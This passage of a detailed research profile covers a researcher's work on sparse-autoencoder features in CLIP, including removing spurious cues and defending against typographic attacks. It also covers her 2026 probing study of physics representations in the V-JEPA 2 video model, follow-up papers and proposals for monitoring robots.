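The score also doesn't account for meaning. A feature that equally promotes "carrot" and "organization" scores as well as one that equally promotes two synonyms, as the paper acknowledges. It is also unclear why most features fail. Some may have no effect on the output, and others may work only in combination. The strength used for the count, 150, may also push the network into states it never normally enters. In other cases, the vocabulary may lack the right word. For example, one feature promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", but none of them clearly over the others.

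### Switching features off

Joseph and colleagues then tested whether removing features could correct CLIP's mistakes. Two of the tests involved spurious correlations, where a model relies on a cue that often accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to classify people as male or female without being misled by blond hair. In Waterbirds, a collection of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds regardless of the background.

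For each layer, they set to zero the features that were more active on average when the misleading attribute was present. They chose the cut-off for "more active" on validation images and measured accuracy on separate test images. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where the model does worst. In a strict version, they chose the cut-off that was best for both overall and worst-group accuracy. In a relaxed version, they let other groups lose up to 4% in accuracy. The table gives the highest worst-group accuracy in any layer, in per cent.

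| Components set to zero | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.78 | 77.78 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| Random SAE features | 77.78 | 78.89 | 22.43 | 22.59 |
| Selected neurons | 78.89 | 80.56 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| Selected SAE features | 81.11 | 86.67 | 24.61 | 36.60 |

In the best cases, overall accuracy did not fall. In the relaxed CelebA test, it rose from 92.78% to 94.72%. The random-feature control shows that the gain comes from choosing the right features, not from disturbing the network.

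The strict gains are small. The CelebA scores are all consistent with a worst group of 180 photographs, which would make the rise from 77.78% to 81.11% a difference of six photographs. The features were also more likely than the neurons to score well by chance, because the paper reports the best of several SAEs for each layer. But luck is an unlikely explanation for the CelebA results, because the selected features improved on the baseline in all twelve layers. On Waterbirds, even the relaxed result of 36.6% is worse than random guessing, so CLIP still classified many birds by their background.

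Hair colour was easiest to remove in the later layers and backgrounds in the earlier ones. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a feature spread across the image, such as water, becomes entangled with other features sooner than one confined to a single place.

The third test was the typographic attack, such as writing "tiger" across a photograph of something else. Joseph and colleagues added words to ImageNet photographs, found the features in the last layer that responded to the writing, and included other features with similar directions. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the total. Switching them off cost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. The main competitor was Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that inserts a learned token before each category name in CLIP's text input. These are the accuracies on three sets of attacked images:

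| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE features off | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

On its own, the SAE method came close to Defense-Prefix, which was designed for the job, beating it by one point on one set and losing on the other two. The two methods are easy to combine, since Defense-Prefix changes the text network's input and the SAE method changes the image network. The paper's abstract describes the result as state of the art, which is true mainly of the combination.

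These experiments show that some SAE features clearly affect CLIP's output, which settles part of Joseph's 2024 worry that features like the pie one might be mere accompaniments. Features also worked better than neurons for removing an unwanted attribute, but most features failed the steering test. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) later reported that steering CLIP with SAE features can reduce its accuracy when the SAE reconstructs the images' activations poorly, and proposed turning steering off in those cases.

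Her question about superposition and mixed selectivity remains open. The steering paper calls neurons "polysemantic" (responding to several unrelated things) based on the images that activate them most, the kind of evidence she had criticised. Answering the question would also require checking what activates neurons moderately. There is still no gold standard either, although steerability gives researchers a number to compare.

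### Work with others, the CVPR workshop and mentoring

*Too Late to Recall*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, examines why a language model often recalls fewer facts about a thing from a picture than from its name. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found this problem in 11 of 14 vision-language models, even when the model had identified the object correctly. Language models look up facts in their early layers, but in the weaker models the object becomes recognisable only in the middle layers, after the lookup should have happened. Copying the early-layer outputs from the text-only model into three of the weaker models recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when the researchers copied them into random positions. Constantin Venhoff led the project and ran all the experiments. Joseph gave feedback and helped with the manuscript.

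Joseph is the third author of *Sparse CLIP*, an ICLR 2026 paper whose first author is Chuan Qin of Meta. Qin and colleagues trained CLIP from the start with a much wider output, of 55,296 numbers, and a ReLU that forces most of them to zero, rather than fitting an SAE to a finished model. The sparse model averaged 75.6% accuracy on six classification tests, against 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP, but was worse at matching images with captions. Most of its features responded to both pictures and words, so researchers could name them by finding the words that activated them. The wider output gives the image network 14% more parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the gains come from the extra parameters or from sparsity.

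Joseph also lists four papers from 2025 with other first authors: *From Noise to Narrative* (Praneet Suresh), on hallucinations in transformers; *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Ryota Takatsuki), on a method called the diffusion steering lens; *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff); and *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Thomas Fel), on concepts in DINO.

The Prisma and steering papers both appeared at a June 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Joseph opened the programme with a 50-minute tutorial on Prisma. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* lists eight organisers, including Tamar Rott Shaham and Joseph's co-author Yossi Gandelsman, but not Joseph. In their proposal on Manifund, the organisers said they knew of no earlier workshop on the subject at a computer vision conference.

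By then she had also changed sides at MATS. Stackforce lists her as a co-mentor for multimodal interpretability from January to April 2025.

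## Physics inside video models and her current role, 2025–2026

At Meta, Joseph moved from still images to video and took up a question that cognitive scientists have long debated about people, which is how they reason about physical events. For example, someone who sees a ball roll behind a sofa expects it to come out on the other side. One view is that the mind works something like a video game's physics engine, which keeps a few variables for each object, such as position and velocity, and reuses them for every judgement. Another is that people use different rules and shortcuts for different tasks. Several reviews treat these views as ends of a continuum.

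Video world models form internal representations of how scenes change, which can support prediction or planning. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) asked whether these models represent physics with reusable variables or with task-specific representations. They concluded that the representations are task-specific. Their evidence is strong on where physical information becomes readable in the models, but weaker on whether the models lack reusable physical variables.

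Earlier work had tested the behaviour of such models with methods from infant research. Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* (2025) describes one infant test, in which a board moves towards a hidden glass of water and keeps going as if the glass weren't there, which surprises many six-month-olds. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar reaction in video models, treating a large prediction error as surprise. Models that predict in a learned representation space passed tests of object permanence and shape consistency, unlike models that predict pixels. Quentin Garrido is also the second author of Joseph's paper, which looks for the source of this ability inside the network.

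### V-JEPA 2 and linear probes

The study's main model is Meta's V-JEPA 2, a vision transformer extended to video. During training, the software hides parts of a video. An encoder turns the visible parts into vectors, and a predictor estimates the vectors for the hidden parts, so the model doesn't have to predict every pixel of, say, a fluttering leaf. According to notes on the paper by the blogger chrisg777, Meta then froze the encoder and trained another predictor on a small amount of interaction data so a robot could use it to plan actions.

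Joseph and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with VideoMAE-v2, which also learns from partly hidden videos but has to reconstruct the missing pixels. They studied only the encoders. V-JEPA 2 cuts a 16-frame clip into blocks 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames deep. This gives a 14 × 14 grid at each of eight time steps, or 1,568 tokens. In the Large version, each token is a vector of 1,024 numbers that passes through 24 layers.

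A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that tests what information a layer contains. It calculates

ŷ = Wh + b

where h is the average of all the token vectors at one layer and ŷ is the estimate, such as the ball's speed. Training adjusts only W and b, and the encoder stays fixed. The researchers train a new probe for each layer and test it on videos it hasn't seen. For quantities such as speed, they score it by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average.

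A good score means that a weighted sum of the layer's activations is enough to recover the quantity. The layer may still contain the information when the score is poor, because it may be in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or averaging the tokens may have blurred it. Joseph and colleagues therefore also used a more powerful probe that keeps the patches separate.

### What becomes readable a third of the way through

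The first task was to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones in a test set called IntPhys. French Tech Journal's *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* describes three of the impossible clips: a cube appears from nowhere, another disappears behind a wall and never comes out, and a ball reverses direction in mid-flight. Each impossible clip is paired with a possible one that differs only at one "breakpoint" frame, so colour and texture don't show which is which.

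In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes scored about 50%, no better than chance. About a third of the way through, accuracy jumped to 85–95%. Joseph and colleagues named this depth the Physics Emergence Zone. It is around layer 8 in the 24-layer model and at a similar relative depth in the two larger ones. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller versions did not show it reliably.

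Accuracy peaked in the middle third of the network and fell towards the output. As a check, Joseph and colleagues trained a new V-JEPA 2 predictor on each layer's output and measured its prediction error on impossible events. The middle layers again worked best, so engineers who use only the final layer's output may be discarding useful physical information.

They then made their own videos of a single ball moving in a straight line, 392 at constant speed and 280 with constant acceleration, so they knew every quantity exactly. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but could read the direction of motion reliably only in the Physics Emergence Zone.

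Layers before the Zone already contain some information about direction, but it is tied to particular places in the frame. A probe that averages over all the patches can partly combine it. Between layers 7 and 8, single patches start to carry enough information to reveal the direction by themselves, and a probe trained on one half of the frame begins to work on the other half. The main change in the Zone is therefore in how the network arranges the information.

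Joseph and colleagues also argue that the network does not derive acceleration from velocity, as a physics engine might, because both are readable at the same depth. The videos can't establish this because every accelerating ball starts from rest and moves for two-thirds of a second, so its average speed in metres per second is always a third of its acceleration. A probe that detects average speed will therefore also predict acceleration correctly. Videos with varied starting speeds would separate the two.

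The result for direction also held on CLEVRER, a set of videos with several moving objects, although the probes there explained at most about 35% of the variance. Detecting shuffled frames also showed a jump at the Zone, but counting objects, classifying photographs and classifying everyday actions did not. The tasks that show the jump depend on the order of events across the whole clip.

### Whether the two tasks share a mechanism

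If the model worked like a physics engine, it might use the direction of motion to judge whether a video is possible. Joseph and colleagues compared the directions in activation space used by the motion-direction probes with those used by the IntPhys probes. At layer 8 of the Large model, the motion-direction probes span 136 of the 1,024 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture 13.3% of any other subspace on average, and the measured overlap with the IntPhys probes was 12.9%. The average angle between the two sets was 69°, which is also what chance would produce.

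This rules out only a simple kind of reuse, not reuse in general as they say. A ball that reverses in mid-flight is impossible whether it was going left or right, so no particular direction of motion indicates impossibility. Even a real physics engine would store a ball's velocity separately from whether its path was possible. The network could use direction to calculate whether a video is possible and still keep the two in unrelated dimensions. A better test would erase the direction information at layer 8 and check whether later layers could still identify impossible videos.

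In the next experiment, Joseph and colleagues looked instead for shared mechanisms. Some attention heads in the Zone attend mostly to tokens that are close in space and time, while others attend to more distant ones. In these layers only, the researchers set the attention between nearby tokens to zero and rescaled the rest. They measured spatial distance in patches and time in steps of two frames.

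| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | IntPhys accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Both, within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Performance on both video tasks fell while classification of ImageNet photographs changed little, and Joseph and colleagues concluded that the two video tasks depend on the same local attention. But the two tasks suffer most from different cuts. Removing attention within three time steps reduces IntPhys performance to nearly chance but leaves direction mostly readable. The combined cut makes direction almost unreadable, while IntPhys performance keeps about 40% of its original advantage over chance.

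Removing only the attention within three patches leaves direction at 0.95, and removing only the attention within one time step leaves it at 0.94. The network can apparently recover direction by either route and fails only when it loses both. Accuracy on IntPhys is more fragile, dropping to 71.4% when attention within a single patch is removed. The two tasks may share some heads, but these results don't show that the network uses them in the same way for both.

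The larger cuts are also hardly "local". With eight time steps, removing attention within three steps eliminates 44 of the 64 possible pairings of time steps, including every token's attention to its own time step. The most extreme combined cut reduces ImageNet accuracy to 11.2%, so the damage is specific to video tasks only when the cuts are fairly small.

### The ring and the steering test

Direction is an awkward quantity for a network to store as a single number, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction. V-JEPA 2 uses something closer to a compass. Many units in the MLP layers at the end of the Zone respond most strongly to one preferred direction and less and less as the ball's path turns away from it. Joseph and colleagues fitted each unit's activation y with

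y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

where θ is the ball's direction. A unit with β₁ = 3 and β₂ = 4, for example, prefers a direction of about 53°. The preferred directions of the units cover the full circle and form a ring. The first layer has no such organisation, and speed has no ring at any depth they report.

Changing the activations along this ring was not enough to change the direction a probe decoded. To find out how widely the network spreads the information, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed the dimensions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until the probes failed. In the Zone, probes for direction failed after roughly 40–50 rounds.

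They then tried to steer it. At layer 8, changing the activations along one probe's axis left the decoded direction more than 80° from the target, on average. Changing them along all the probes' axes reduced the error to less than 0.5°.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the method solves for activations that make those same probes output the target. In a fairer test, described in an appendix, Joseph and colleagues built the steering from 240 videos, applied it to 103 others, and measured the result with a probe trained separately on those 103. The average error fell from 82.9° to 11.9° with 20 probes, but stayed above 50° with five or fewer. The separate probe's own error on unaltered videos was 4.9°, so the steering worked well, though not to within half a degree.

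Even this test measures only the probe's output at the layer where the researchers made the change. It doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 would then predict the ball somewhere else. They could test this by giving the altered activations to the model's predictor and examining its forecast. This also limits their comparison with language models, where a single direction can often control whether a model refuses a request. Researchers judge that kind of steering by the model's output, as Joseph did in her CLIP experiments.

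Joseph and colleagues state several limits of their work. They studied encoders trained on partly hidden video, and models that generate video may differ. Their methods measure which information is accessible but give only rough evidence of what causes what. Models may represent natural scenes differently from the toy-ball videos, and neither task isolates forces or contact between objects.

### Two follow-ups

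Two papers soon followed up on this work. In May 2026, *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) tried to steer the possible-or-impossible classification itself in VideoMAE-base, a small 12-layer model. Alam trained a probe at layer 5 and added its weight vector to the activations. This pushed the reported probability that a video was impossible to 1 or 0, depending on the vector's sign.

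Alam measured the effect with the same probe that supplied the vector, and moving activations along a probe's axis is bound to change its score, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the need to steer direction along dozens of axes. Alam also reports that adding the vector after layer 5 has no effect and takes this as evidence that the physics is localised, but a change at layer 6 can't affect a reading taken at layer 5.

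Alam's other results partly support Joseph's. The representations of the verdict and the direction of motion were again nearly at right angles. But the verdict took up only two or three dimensions, compared with roughly 20 in Joseph's paper, and probe accuracy barely rose, from 69.8% at layer 0 to a peak of 70.1% at layer 5. Alam calls these layers a Physics Emergence Zone, but the flat curve is closer to what Joseph and colleagues saw in the smaller VideoMAE-v2 models.

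The June follow-up, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, is a better check on the depth of the Zone. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) probed several V-JEPA and VideoMAE models and LTX-Video, a video generator, on two newer benchmarks. In IntPhys2, a model has to rank both physically possible clips in a scene above both impossible ones, which random guessing achieves one time in six. With a small neural network as the probe, V-JEPA 2 scored 16% a quarter of the way through its layers and 54% at three-quarters. On the other benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs, it scored highest at the final layer, with 86%.

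They agree with Joseph and colleagues that physical information is hard to read in early layers, but disagree about where it peaks. The result on Minimal Video Pairs also contradicts the idea that this information generally fades towards the output. They can't settle whether there is a sharp jump one third of the way through the network, because they tested only four depths, about 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and the jump would fall between the first two.

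The choice of probe also mattered. On Minimal Video Pairs, the best linear probe for V-JEPA 2 got 47.9% of pairs right, while a probe that could compare moments in time got 94.4%. Where physics "emerges" therefore depends partly on the test and the probe. LTX-Video's signal was weaker overall but strongest in the middle of the network. This was a first result for the kind of model that Joseph and colleagues had left out.

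### The parallel with the brain's motion areas

In primates, many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) feed into area MT. MT neurons combine signals over larger regions of the visual field and respond to motion in a preferred direction almost wherever it occurs. Their preferred directions cover the full circle, as do those of the units in V-JEPA 2. Joseph had compared mouse recordings with motion-detecting networks at Janelia, and this similarity between V-JEPA 2 and MT is the closest her later work comes to that subject.

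The best match with the visual cortex is the change between layers 7 and 8, from scattered local signals to a direction that a probe can read anywhere in the frame. A probe can read speed before direction, which fits less well because many V1 neurons already prefer one direction within their small part of the scene. The ring is weaker evidence because sines and cosines are a natural way for any system to represent an angle. Joseph and colleagues relied on published accounts of the cortex and did not compare the model's activations with brain recordings.

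The February 2026 abstract of *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* doesn't mention the brain. In the version that Meta listed on 3 July, written for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Joseph and colleagues call the representations "brain-like" and write that the order of speed and direction mirrors the path from visual area V1 to area MT. The wording in the conference's lay summary is more cautious, stating that the representations "resemble aspects of biological vision".

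### The case for safer robots

The February paper's impact statement mentioned no specific consequences for society. A later version, subtitled "Toward Safe Embodied AI", makes safety its main argument. According to the abstract on her Mila page, robots and other physical agents fail differently from language models, because an error about trajectory, force or contact can do immediate and irreversible harm. Developers increasingly use video models in these systems to perceive the world and predict what will happen. Joseph and her co-authors argue that trusting the models in that role requires understanding what they represent.

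They suggest monitoring the model while the robot runs. The monitor could read the middle layers instead of the output, and track many features at once as well as the local attention heads in the Physics Emergence Zone. For example, it might compare an approaching object's direction, as read at layer 8, with another sensor's measurement and stop the robot if the two differ.

The advice to use middle layers follows fairly directly from the results, although Punzo and colleagues' work suggests that developers should check the best depth for each task. The case for following many features is less clear, because steering direction took many dimensions but a single probe could read it to within about 5°. More features would help mainly if part of the code failed or someone tampered with it. The February paper also did not test two of the three dangers in the abstract, force and contact.

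*Open questions in physical AI safety* sets different priorities. It argues that existing methods already handle the physics of safe action well, such as avoiding collisions and limiting force, mostly regardless of which model controls the robot. The new problem, it says, is judging whether an action is right in context, such as knowing not to put a soft toy on a hot stove. If so, Joseph's monitors would add most where ordinary safeguards depend on the model's own perception. For example, a force limit can soften a collision, but it can't detect that the robot has misjudged the path of a ball.

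Joseph has also presented the physics study to other researchers, including in an online talk for Cohere Labs' open science community. Nahid Alam, who wrote the May follow-up, co-leads the group that hosted the talk. The brain-like codes are prominent in both the talk's description and French Tech Journal's article. According to the article, robots will need internal representations that people can audit and control. The article also links to a longer explainer by Joseph.

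### Her position in 2026

The February 2026 paper lists Joseph's affiliations as Mila, McGill and FAIR, which is part of Meta Superintelligence Labs. In May, her website described her as a researcher on FAIR's JEPA team, the leader of Meta's interpretability community and a PhD candidate. In June, Cohere Labs' page for her talk, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, gave the same role at Meta and described the interpretability community as internal to the company.

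Her advisers, Blake Richards and Mike Rabbat, are joint last authors of the physics paper. Rabbat has since left Meta. ICLR's *Invited Talk # 5* (2026) lists him under AMI Labs, which develops world models. In June 2026, French Tech Journal listed him as the company's vice-president of world models and a co-founder, alongside Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. Joseph was not on that staff list, and it is unclear whether Rabbat still co-supervises her. In November 2026, her Mila page still listed her as a PhD student at McGill.
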